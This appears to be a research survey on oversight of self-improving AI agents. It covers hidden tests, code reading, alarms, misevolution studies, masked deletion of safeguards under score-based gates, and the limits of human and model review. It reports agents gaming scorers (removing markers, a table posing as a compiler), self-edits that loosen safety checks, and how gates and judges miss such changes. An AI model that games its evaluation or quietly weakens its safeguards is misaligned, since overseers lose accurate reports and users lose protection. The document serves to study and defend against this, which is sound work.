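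| Case | Would hidden tests catch it? | Would reading catch it? | Would the alarm catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table in place of a compiler | Yes, it passed none | Yes, there is no compiler in the code | Yes, it scored 44 points above the real compiler |
| Database features that don't combine | Yes, it passed 35% | Probably not, the code looks normal | No, full visible scores are common |
| Removed markers | No, if they rely on the same markers | Yes, the edit history showed it | Probably not, it beat agent 96 by a sixth of the scale |
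| Credit for a failed quantum code | No, if they use the same formula | Yes, if the reader checks validity | No, the gain was about 0.01 |
| 240 single dips | Probably not, they test repeating signals | Yes, the notebook stated the plan | Unknown, Ganesan doesn't give the gain |

**Hidden tests** have the strongest evidence behind them, and some systems now use them to decide which rewrites to keep. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, AIDE², which rewrites the code of an agent that works on machine-learning and programming problems. The agent sees a public score while it works, but AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if the agent's finished solutions score higher on private data. In eight days, it kept seven of 99 rewrites.

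Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on 38 pairings of a kernel with a model to train, none of which had influenced the selection. The starting agent's kernels were faster when run alone but not when used in training in 21 of the pairings (55%), compared with 12 (32%) for the final agent's. For an agent that engineers had developed over two years, the figure was 39%. The fall is encouraging, but the researchers couldn't identify which rewrites had caused it. They also didn't compare AIDE² with a version that selected rewrites by public score, so the hidden grading may not be responsible. One rewrite added a reminder to the model that private data would decide its score.

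Hidden data doesn't help if the scoring rule itself is wrong, because the error can inflate the hidden score too. After Ganesan fixed the first planet scorer, the score of one set of claims fell from 94.5 to 30.5 on the public data and from 77.5 to 21.75 on the hidden data.

Hidden tests can also have the same gaps as the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 programs, but the suite checked only that valid programs ran correctly. SpecBench's tests showed that the compiler failed to reject some invalid programs, which more tests from the original suite would not have revealed.

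A developer can check the scorer by running it on solutions whose quality is known. Ganesan's system does this automatically, but it still approved a scorer that gave better solutions lower scores. The checks tested whether the scorer accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it ranked the valid ones correctly.

**Reading the code and records** can reveal an exploit that the score does not show, and models can do much of the reading. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 17 models hacked 30.5% of open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of narrower coding tasks without being told to. In a separate test, a panel of models that read only the submitted code missed 33 of 505 confirmed hacks. Zhao and colleagues cite mixed results from two benchmarks. Model judges detected reward hacking better than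 hidden tests did on one, but GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of cases on the other.

Ordinary code can do some of this work more reliably. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds watchers to command-line tasks to record whether the agent used a hidden solution or read the tests. Nobody has to interpret the agent's behaviour, but the watchers can detect only the kinds of hack the designers anticipated. The code that records the evidence also has to be outside the agent's control, unlike the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

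The reader may still have to decide whether a change to the scoring is sabotage or a repair. One of AIDE²'s tasks had a faulty scoring script that crashed on every test case if any one failed. The final agent included a patch that prevented this. Like the removal of the markers, the patch changed how the evaluation worked, and it would also have raised the agent's score whenever a case failed. But it corrected a real fault, which is visible in the code but not in the score that a gate checks.

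**Alarms on large gains** need few resources, but there is little evidence on how well they work. Ganesan's system holds an edit to its own harness for human review if the edit raises the score by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system has graded only one edit to its harness, which gained 0.017 on its practice tasks, so the alarm has never gone off. An exploit spread over several small edits would not trigger it.

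Some large gains are genuine. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 56 points on one benchmark, mainly by preventing crashes. An alarm would have flagged both this gain and the fake compiler's, and somebody would have had to read the code to tell which was genuine.

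## How accepted edits remove safeguards

An edit can pass every check described so far and still make an agent less safe. It can improve results on the test tasks, without gaming the metric, while weakening a protection that those tasks never need. Chen and colleagues describe this as one possible way for agents to drift, in which selection by score can keep updates whose safety assumptions don't hold where the agent later uses them. Several studies since 2025 have measured the loss of safety, and one from October 2026 traces how acceptance gates allow it.

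### Misevolution by four routes

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. The researchers tested changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

Training on self-generated tasks lowered the safety scores of all the models tested. One agent that operates a computer had avoided phishing sites before this training but no longer did so afterwards. Of the four routes, only this training changes the model's weights.

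To test memory, researchers had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench Verified three times and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share it carried out rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because with the strategies it neither refused nor succeeded in about a quarter of cases.

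Another memory experiment closely resembles the shop case. A simulated service agent stored its past actions with customers' ratings, and the researchers checked its behaviour every ten rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned from this that refunds earn good ratings.

Shao and colleagues used AFlow to improve the workflow of a system that writes code. The winning workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them in a final step. The system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The workflow looks harmless, but its final step tended to favor the most detailed attempt, which for a harmful request can be the most harmful one.

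The tool results are harder to interpret because they are not before-and-after comparisons. Eight models created a tool for one task and reused it in a second, riskier one, and on average 65.5% of the 25 cases ended unsafely. In a separate test, six models read popular GitHub projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, and even the most cautious model refused to turn only 7.28% of them into tools. These results may mostly show that models write insecure code and miss hidden attacks, whether or not they keep their tools.

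Simple warnings helped but didn't restore the original level of safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Asking the most cautious model to first assess each project's safety raised its refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%.

### What newer models show

The memory result has held up best. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different team from SpecBench's) gave seven models experience from harmless tasks only. All seven then carried out harmful requests more often on all three benchmarks. On a set of harmful web-browser tasks, the rate rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 48% to 61% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

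A longer prompt can also change a model's behaviour, so the team replaced the saved experience with ordinary instructions of the same length. DeepSeek-V3.2 then carried out 49% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 64% with experience saved during use, so the content of the memories seems to matter. Most describe how to get something done, and hardly any describe when to stop. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse harmless requests too. *MemEvoBench* (2026) also found that removing the evolved memory substantially lowered the rate of unsafe responses.

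Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) argue in *SEABench* that comparing average safety before and after an agent's updates, as earlier work did, can't link a particular failure to those updates. They ran pairs of personal assistants, one that could edit itself and one that couldn't, on the same tasks, using Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The self-editing assistants completed more of the final tests (47.2% compared with 35.7%), but they behaved unsafely in 316 of 720, while the fixed assistants never did.

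Selection largely explains that contrast, because the researchers used a TextGrad-based search to look for tasks on which only the self-editing assistant failed. Across all the tasks the search tried, the self-editing assistants failed 32% of the time and the fixed ones 24%. These rates give a fairer comparison, though the tasks were still written to provoke failures.

Some updates removed safeguards outright. In one, an assistant wrote a tool that hid private details only if the caller asked, whereas previously they had been hidden by default. Other updates let the assistant skip a confirmation when a task was urgent or reused a familiar workflow. Edits to tools and skills caused failures in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for edits to operating instructions and 37% for edits to memory.

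In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested saved skills in Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. In their example, a user asks for a Git hook (a script that runs automatically during work with Git) that sends a project's secret settings to an outside address, and the agent saves the procedure as the standard one. A later user who asks only for the standard hooks also gets the one that leaks the settings. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and learning method, and in 15 of them the agent caused harm in a new session with harmless requests. However, half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious by design, and every agent ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. The study therefore shows that unsafe behaviour can persist in a skill, but not that harmless work produces it.

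None of these 2026 studies repeats the workflow test. Together they support the claim that an agent's own updates can also make it less safe when it runs on a newer model than those Shao and colleagues used. The size of the effect depends heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks.

### When deleting a safeguard changes nothing

These studies measure whether an agent behaves less safely after an update. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies a loss of safeguards that may not affect behaviour at first.

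The shop has two overlapping ownership rules, one for discussing accounts and one for sending refunds. Suppose an edit deletes the refund rule. The agent still turns away a stranger who asks for a refund, because he fails the account rule. The employee could test the edited prompt on a hundred fraud attempts and see no difference. But the shop now depends on the account rule alone, and deleting it would let the stranger through.

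So and colleagues call the first deletion "masked", because the remaining safeguard hides its effect. They measure what it removes as the margin, the smallest number of safeguards whose loss would let the harm through:

| Rules in the prompt | Can a stranger get the refund? | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Both | No | 2 |
| Account rule only | No | 1 |
| Refund rule only | No | 1 |
| Neither | Yes | 0 |

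Models make occasional mistakes even with good rules, so the formal definition allows a small amount of harm. Let $T$ be the set of safeguards in a harness and $h(T)$ the share of risky tasks on which the agent causes the harm. The harness counts as protected if $h(T)$ is at most 5%. Its margin is

$$m(T)=\min\{\,|T\setminus T'| \;:\; T'\subseteq T,\; h(T')>0.05\,\},$$

where $T'$ is what remains after some deletions and $|T\setminus T'|$ is the number deleted. A deletion is masked if the harness is protected both before and after it. It is exposing if the harness is protected only before.

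Both terms depend on the model. A rule protects the shop only if the model follows it, so changing the model can change the margin even when the text stays the same.

A test for harm is unlikely to catch a masked deletion. By definition, a harness with a masked deletion causes harm on at most 5% of risky tasks, so a test on four such tasks has at most a 19% chance of showing new harm. If the deletion adds harm on 0.8% of risky tasks, a test must include about 200 to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

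### Drift and selection

If the gate can't detect the lost margin, the decision depends on what the deletion does to the score. Let $g$ be the average change in score per task when the safeguard goes, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that change from task to task, and $n$ the number of tasks in the batch. So and colleagues combine them into

$$z=\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma},$$

which measures how clearly the effect stands out from the noise. They compare a greedy gate, which keeps any edit that raises the score, with a paired gate, which applies a significance test like SAGE's. The chances that each gate accepts the deletion are approximately

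$$P_{\text{greedy}}\approx\Phi(z),\qquad P_{\text{paired}}\approx\Phi(z-1.645).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal random value falls below $z$, and 1.645 is the threshold for a test at the 5% level.

When the safeguard neither helps nor hurts the score, $z$ is close to zero, and whether the gate accepts the deletion depends mostly on noise. This is what So and colleagues call **drift**, a term from population genetics. The formula gives the greedy gate a 50% chance of accepting the deletion and the paired gate a 5% chance. The greedy gate's real rate is somewhat lower because it rejects ties; it accepted about 40% of "edits" in replays where nothing had changed. At that rate, a rule that has no effect on the score may not survive many proposals to delete it.

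**Selection** occurs when the safeguard lowers the score, so that deleting it is a real gain by the metric. Suppose the refund rule adds one question too many, and one honest customer in ten gives up before answering. Deleting the rule then wins on 10% of messages and loses on none, which makes $g$ 0.1 and $\sigma$ 0.3. The chances of acceptance are:

| Messages in the batch | Greedy gate (formula) | Paired gate (formula) | Paired gate (exact calculation) |
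|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93% | 44% | 4% |
| 40 | 98% | 68% | 37% |
| 120 | over 99% | 98% | 99% |

For small batches, the formula overstates the chance that the deletion is accepted, because an edit with fewer than five wins can't pass the exact test, even if it has no losses. In both columns for the paired gate, the rule is more likely to be deleted when the batch is larger. More test messages protect the shop from edits that win by luck, but this edit wins because it serves honest customers better and nothing in the batch requires the second rule.

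### 411 editing loops

So and colleagues tested this account in two environments, each with one kind of harm and four written safeguards.

In AppWorld, the agent's notes contain logins for several apps. On risky tasks, the login for the app it needs belongs to another user, and using it is the harm. The first safeguard labels every note with its owner's name. The second requires the agent to use a noted login only if it matches the requester's own. The third has the agent check whose account it has entered, and the fourth forbids acting on anyone else's account.

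The other environment, OpsSim, simulates a computer operations service. The agent deletes old files and locks, and it causes harm if it deletes one that is still in use. The most important safeguard is to ask the owner before deleting anything.

The researchers first measured the harm in each environment under all 16 combinations of the four safeguards. In AppWorld, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model, misused another user's login on 69% of risky tasks when it had no safeguards. Either the owner labels or the matching rule was enough to prevent this, while the other two safeguards only reduced it. The full set therefore had a margin of 2, because both the owner labels and the matching rule had to be removed before the misuse could return.

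They then ran 411 loops with ten different gate rules. In 393 of them, the program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard in each round, usually for eight rounds, and the gate accepted or rejected each deletion. In the other 18, a model could rewrite the text freely. A typical batch had 40 tasks, about four of them risky.

### Safeguards lost by chance

In AppWorld, deleting any one safeguard made little difference to the score, so these loops tested for drift. The greedy gate accepted 48% of the proposed deletions and the paired gate 4%. Greedy gates left five of six harnesses unprotected, four of them with no safeguards, while paired gates left none of six unprotected.

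The greedy gates, which tested only for task success, accepted 32 masked deletions. The test batches behind those decisions included 114 risky tasks, but the edited harness caused no new harm on any of them, so the test results gave no warning. The deletions also brought no lasting benefit. The greedy gates' final harnesses solved 35.8% of ordinary new tasks, compared with 40.0% for the original.

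The paired gate protected the harness by rejecting almost everything. It would have accepted a real improvement of 7.5 points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. The paired gate also only slows drift, because each new proposal could be falsely accepted. Assuming constant acceptance rates, So and colleagues project that 19% of harnesses with a paired gate would be unprotected after 64 rounds and 77% after 200.

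### Safeguards lost because they cost something

In OpsSim, limiting the agent's steps can make safeguards interfere with ordinary tasks. With three steps per task, the agent solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Under this limit, seven of 12 loops with the paired gate lost protection, not far below the 11 of 12 with the greedy gate.

They also varied the cost of one safeguard by itself. With four steps per task, the safeguards cost nothing as long as the file's owner answered the agent's question. The researchers then had the owner stay silent on some tasks, so that an agent that waited for permission failed them. The table shows how many of six harnesses lost protection under the paired gate:

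| Ordinary tasks lost to the safeguards | 20-task batches | 40-task batches | 120-task batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0 of 6 | – |
| 3% | – | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8% | – | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15% | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | – |
| 32% | – | 4 of 6 | – |

At a cost of 15%, all six harnesses stayed protected under gates with 20-task batches but lost their protection under gates with 40-task batches. Before running the loops, So and colleagues had used a simulation to predict roughly where each batch size would fail. The results for 120-task batches are less reliable because the researchers had only 60 tasks of each kind and drew some of them repeatedly. If the gate had counted each task only once, it would have rejected four of the ten deletions it accepted.

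A model that edits freely seldom deletes a whole safeguard. In the 18 natural loops, the researchers asked the model to make the harness cheaper, and it mostly loosened the wording of checks. One rewrite told the agent to check the account after logging in only when it was unsure who owned the login, but an agent that has picked up the wrong login without noticing has no reason to be unsure. With the rewritten check as its only safeguard, the agent misused logins in 63% of runs, up from 38% with the original wording.

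The gates in these loops accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. The ten edits raised the success rate on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points, so they were probably real improvements by that measure, the only one the gates used.

### Testing for harm as well as success

An obvious remedy is to reject any edit that causes new harm. So and colleagues tried this in AppWorld at two levels of thoroughness. Each gate ran six loops, and the last column shows how often the final harnesses misused logins when a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, replaced DeepSeek:

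| Gate | Unprotected harnesses | Average margin | Misuse with the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, rejects new harm on the batch's risky tasks | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, tests each new version in 120 risky runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Paired, with no test for harm | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The harm tests detected exposing deletions well. Even the smaller test found new harm in 14 of 18 exposing deletions, but in only two of 29 masked deletions. With 120 runs, the gate kept every harness protected, but the margin still fell to 1 in five of the six. Gates preserved more of the margin when they froze the safety text or tested the harness with each safeguard removed in turn.

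A large harm test is enough to prevent the deletion of safeguards that don't overlap. In a version of OpsSim where each safeguard blocked a different harm, the 120-run test rejected every deletion that the greedy gate would have accepted.

### The same harness with a weaker model

A company may move a finished harness to another model because the supplier updates the old one or because a cheaper one is good enough. In the clearest example of how this can go wrong, a gate that checked every risky task in its batch for new harm accepted three deletions in a row, leaving only one of the harness's four safeguards, the rule about matching logins. With DeepSeek, the reduced harness misused logins in 2.5% of runs, well within the limit, but with Qwen3-30B it did so in 57.5%. The original harness, with all four safeguards, caused no misuse with either model.

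Either the owner labels or the matching rule was enough for DeepSeek, but Qwen3-30B depended mainly on the labels. With Qwen3-30B, misuse occurred in two of 200 runs when the harness kept the labels and at least one other safeguard, in nine of 40 when it kept only the labels, and in 89 of 200 when it lacked them. The margin under one model is therefore only a rough guide to the danger under another.

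Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks in AppWorld, so it would not be a sensible choice for this job. With two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the harness with only the matching rule misused logins in at most 5% of runs. The experiment shows that switching models can expose the hidden loss of a safeguard, but the risk is much smaller for a company that moves to a model as capable as its old one.

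### GEPA left the rules alone

The planted deletions show how gates respond to a proposal, but not whether a real optimiser would make it. To test this, So and colleagues ran unmodified GEPA three times on the AppWorld harness, with a budget of 800 scored runs each time. GEPA could edit the text that introduces the notes, the template for each note, the safety rules and a section of tips. The score measured only task success.

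All three final harnesses kept every safety rule word for word, and none caused harm with DeepSeek. One was identical to the original. In the other two, GEPA had rewritten the template so that each note included an instruction to log in with the stored details. One of the rewritten templates included the phrase "Use these exact credentials", and its harness also gained about 3,000 characters of tips on saving steps.

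With Qwen3-30B, these two harnesses misused logins in two and five of 40 runs, while the original did so in none of its 80 runs. Both still included the safety rules against misusing logins. DeepSeek followed those rules over the new instruction, but Qwen3-30B, the weaker model, sometimes didn't. A model judge that read the edits marked every safeguard in both harnesses as intact, which was true of the text. Counting the rules would also have missed the problem, because the margin covers only the safeguards the researchers had listed.

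GEPA's edits also brought little benefit. They raised the score on its validation tasks by up to 22 points, but the final harnesses solved 35% to 45% of new tasks, compared with 40% for the original. The seven cases of misuse occurred on only four tasks, and three runs are too few to estimate how often GEPA would do this.

### How far the results reach

Most of the 411 loops were designed to propose a deletion in every round. They measure how a gate responds to a proposal to delete a safeguard, but can't be used to estimate how often working systems lose safeguards. A normal proposer would suggest deletions less often, and the free rewrites show that it would usually weaken a rule before removing it. The experiments also cover only two kinds of harm, and many results are based on six loops per gate.

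So and colleagues recorded 177 predictions before testing them. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part and they couldn't score the other six. Among the 14 tests behind the main claims, seven predictions held. In three of the others the effect was in the right direction but too small, in two it was stronger than predicted, and in two a gate that tested for harm gave less protection than expected. The researchers developed their account of drift to explain the AppWorld results, after an earlier prediction that selection would operate there failed to replicate. That is partly why the account fits those results, and their predictions about cost and batch size in OpsSim are stronger evidence for it.

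Some written safeguards may also matter less than they appear to, because a capable model behaves well without them. In a simulated retail service, the researchers deleted the policy's instructions to verify customers' identities and to ask for confirmation before making changes. DeepSeek's violation rate changed by at most five percentage points. Without the confirmation instruction, it still asked for confirmation before all 136 changes it made. The tools still enforced the identity check. The shop's refund tool has no such check, so if both rules disappeared, the shop would depend on the model's default behavior.

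## Human review of each edit

The gates that So and colleagues tested compare an agent's results before and after an edit, so they usually can't detect a masked deletion. A person who reads the edit can see that a rule was deleted. If the shop's employee still read every change, she would notice that the refund rule was missing and might remember the fraud that led her to write it.

Reading edits can also reveal a change to how the agent is scored. In the Darwin Gödel Machine work, researchers traced an agent's edits back through the archive and found that the hallucination markers had been removed. Reading each edit also keeps the reviewer familiar with the agent's current instructions, which she needs to know to judge the next edit. How much this helps depends on how many edits there are and how informative their wording is.

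### How many edits one person can read

The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 agents in about two weeks. A person working 40 hours a week would have an hour to read each one. At an assumed $100 an hour, this review would cost $8,000, compared with about $22,000 for the run. A reader can keep up because each new agent has to attempt coding tasks before the search can use its score, which slows the run.

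Prompt searches are even easier to review. In So and colleagues' three GEPA runs, the proposer wrote 181 valid edits and GEPA kept 33. At three minutes each, the developer could read those 33 in less than two hours. The developer could also compare only the final prompt with the original, since customers will never use the intermediate versions.

Reviewers have much more to read when agents write rules as they work, because the number of rules grows with the number of agents. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each writes one rule a day. At three minutes a rule, reading them all takes 50 hours a day. A reviewer who can read carefully for six hours a day can cover 120 agents, so the company needs nine reviewers on duty every day, including weekends.

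Three minutes is probably too short, since a new rule may conflict with an old one. In the experiments by Tayebati and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna's agent averaged 70 active rules in the last quarter of one run. Spending five seconds on each of them would add almost six minutes to every review and bring the company's total review time to about 147 hours a day.

A gate reduces the number of edits a person has to read, but not always by much. Tayebati and colleagues' gate accepted 1,244 rules in 16 runs, just over half of those proposed. Reading them at about three minutes each would take 62 hours.

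### A company where each reviewer's load doubled

The best measurements of reviewers under a growing workload come from ordinary software development. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

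They roughly reached the target after ten months. By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The table shows how review changed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
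| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers therefore seem to have done as much detailed reviewing as before and to have had little capacity for more. Combining the company's figures shows that the number of pull requests with a reviewer's comment rose by about two thirds, while the number without one roughly quadrupled.

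A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing to criticise. He and colleagues also found signs that reviewers were still paying attention. After allowing for size, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. Some of the fall in human review was deliberate, because late in the study the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

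This was one company, with unlimited AI tools and managers who strongly encouraged their use. Data from public projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related repositories from 224 organisations on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests, but weighting the figures by contributor eliminated the gap.

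The rate was lowest, under 30%, for the contributors it calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. But only about half of this group's pull requests were reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use. Part of the difference from other contributors therefore comes from who these people are or which projects they work on, and the agents may have caused the later drop.

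Many code reviewers now use AI. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers had used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and between 13% and 23% had let it write review comments by itself. Interviews suggested that the growing number of pull requests had led people to use AI for review. Only 1% of the sample had no experience of AI review, so these figures are probably too high for developers in general.

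### What steady merge and revert rates show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, less human review didn't lead to an obvious fall in quality. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests into the product as before. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

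The merge rate is weak evidence of code quality because the way reviewers approve changes has itself changed. If they approve everything, the merge rate will be high even if the code is bad. Reverts are more informative, since careless approval should let through more changes that someone later has to undo. He and colleagues interpret the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The figures can't rule out slower or less visible damage. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests rose faster, so reverts became a smaller share of the total. Developers revert a change only after they notice a problem and trace it to that change. The measures leave out security incidents, undiscovered defects and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

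A company would learn even less from the revert rate when the edits are to an agent's safeguards. Nobody has a reason to restore a rule whose deletion is masked, so one would expect a low revert rate whether the edits were harmless or had removed half the shop's protection.

### When people approve almost everything

Claude Code used to ask users for permission before most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that they approve too much, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

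In a test with dangerous commands, testers blocked 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, according to the blog Hyrax, which relays Anthropic's results. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as the session went on.

The testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue explains only part of their poor performance. They may not have recognised the danger, or may have assumed the request was routine. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, which relies on the classifier instead of the user, so an independent replication would be valuable.

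Users behave differently when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, and reject 39% of these plans. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve single commands by reflex. However, a user may reject a plan because she wants something else done, and noticing that takes much less scrutiny than finding a hidden danger.

Like a plan, a change to an agent's instructions affects much of what the agent does later. People may review such changes as carefully as they review plans if the changes are rare, but a reviewer who receives 120 a day will face something closer to a long series of permission requests.

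### Are the edits readable?

A search that selects prompts only by score could end with one that works for no reason a person can understand. Promptbreeder's best prompt for school mathematics, for example, was little more than the word "SOLUTION". Methods that use written feedback generally produce prompts in ordinary English, and one group of researchers thinks this is a safety advantage.

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* argues that a GEPA search has to put any strategy it discovers into the system prompt, because the model's weights don't change. If the metric rewards a trick, GEPA will write instructions for it that a person can read. The researchers expect the same benefit when a search edits the program around a model.

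To test this, they ran GEPA on tasks with exploitable scoring rules. According to the abstract published by MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, the resulting prompts described the reward hacking in "highly interpretable language". When the researchers deleted those descriptions, the model behaved better and kept its legitimate gains. A reviewer may therefore be able to remove one bad sentence from an edit and keep the rest, whereas a gate can only accept or reject all of it. But long prompts also contained distracting, unhelpful instructions that made them harder to interpret, and the researchers explored a way to shorten them.

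The argument is strongest when the agent has to be told about the trick, but text can also change a model's behaviour without describing the change. A reviewer would have noticed the odd trivia in Agrawal and colleagues' deliberately harmful prompt, but could hardly have guessed how far the model's accuracy would fall.

Liu, Xia and colleagues seem to take the opposite view in *Reflection in the Dark*, where they call GEPA's optimisation a black box. They object that its search history doesn't label each edit with the fault it should correct, so a reader can see what changed but has to infer why. In their test on school mathematics with a defective starting prompt, GEPA lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%. Their alternative, VISTA, has a model state a labelled hypothesis about the fault before rewriting the prompt in a separate step.

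Such a label could help the shop's employee see, for instance, that the agent added a sentence about late parcels because it had been refusing valid refunds. But the stated reason may be wrong. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs, edits were no more likely than chance to fix the failures that had prompted them.

### Predicting an edit's effect from its wording

No one seems to have directly tested how well people can predict an edit's effect by reading it. Results from prompt searches suggest that the score is hard to predict. In the OPRO experiments, for example, combining two decent instructions produced one that scored lower than either.

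So and colleagues' natural loops, in which a model rewrote the text freely to make the harness cheaper, provide a few more examples. The proposer gave each edit a title, and the researchers measured the accepted edits again on 20 new tasks, with two runs of each. The table shows five of the ten accepted edits to safety text, with the change in success rate in percentage points:

| Title of the edit | Does it relax a check? | Gate's tasks | New tasks |
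|---|---|---|---|
| "Streamline credential verification" | Yes | +7.5 | +15.0 |
| "Merge credential verification into the login block" | Yes | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| "Bootstrap own credentials once and skip redundant account checks" | Yes | +17.5 | +10.0 |
| "Use supervisor credentials once and skip redundant per-login identity checks" | Yes | +15.0 | −10.0 |
| "Enforce supervisor-mapped credentials before login" | No | +5.0 | +2.5 |

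The third and fourth titles describe nearly the same change, but one edit gained ten points on new tasks and the other lost ten. Ten points is four runs out of 40, so chance may account for much of the difference. Either way, a reviewer couldn't have predicted the difference from the titles.

A reviewer can more easily recognise when an edit relaxes a check. Of the seven accepted edits that do this, five have titles that mention skipping a check, making it conditional or doing it less often. The other two, at the top of the table, have titles that sound like ordinary tidying, so a reviewer would have to read the edits themselves to find the change. It therefore seems better to read an edit to find out what it permits, and to test it to find out whether it improves the results.

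To measure the effect of these relaxations, So and colleagues tested each weakened check from the loops' final harnesses as the only safeguard. The share of risky runs in which harm got through was 19 percentage points higher with the weakened checks than with the originals.

### A model that rejects weakened safeguards

So and colleagues also examined whether a model could do this reading. They took 42 edits to safety text that the loops had already tested, and calculated what would have happened if a model judge had rejected every edit that newly weakened or removed a safeguard:

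| Type of edit | Number | Rejected by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the gate, relaxes a check | 7 | 7 |
| Accepted by the gate, doesn't relax a check | 3 | 0 |
| Rejected by the gate, relaxes a check | 22 | 20 |
| Rejected by the gate, doesn't relax a check | 10 | Not reported |

The first two rows are the best evidence for reading edits. The gates had accepted all ten edits because the agent solved more tasks with them, but the scores did not show that seven of the edits relaxed a check. The judge separated those seven from the other three using only the text.

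The researchers checked only those ten edits by hand. A second model classified the other 32 by whether they relaxed a check, so the figure of 20 out of 22 shows that two models usually agreed, but both could have been wrong. The evidence on false alarms is even more limited, since it comes from three edits.

In a separate check of proposals that had not gone through a loop, the researchers read 12 that the judge had flagged and confirmed nine. They didn't check the unflagged proposals for weakened safeguards that the judge had missed.

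The judge did much worse on GEPA's edits. It flagged 17 of 45 rewrites of the safety rules, but the researchers read those 17 and found that only two relaxed a check. Thirteen had replaced one check with a stricter rule. The original required the agent to compare a login in its notes with the requester's own, and the new version allowed it to use only the logins that the requester's account supplied. The judge counted the loss of the old comparison as a weakening. GEPA had kept three of the stricter rules and neither of the two relaxations.

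The judge also missed the login instruction that GEPA had added to the note template, and that instruction led to harm with a weaker model. Giving the judge a veto would therefore have blocked mostly improvements and let the dangerous change through.

A human reviewer might have done better, especially one who noticed that the new instruction conflicted with the ownership rules, but she would have had to read the template as well as the safety section. A company can't safely save time by reviewing only edits to text it has labelled as safety rules.

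The judge also had a description of how each of the four safeguards worked, which many reviewers lack. A colleague or a model reviewing the shop's prompt would have no such description, because the employee never recorded why she wrote the refund rule.

### Who reviews the edits in practice

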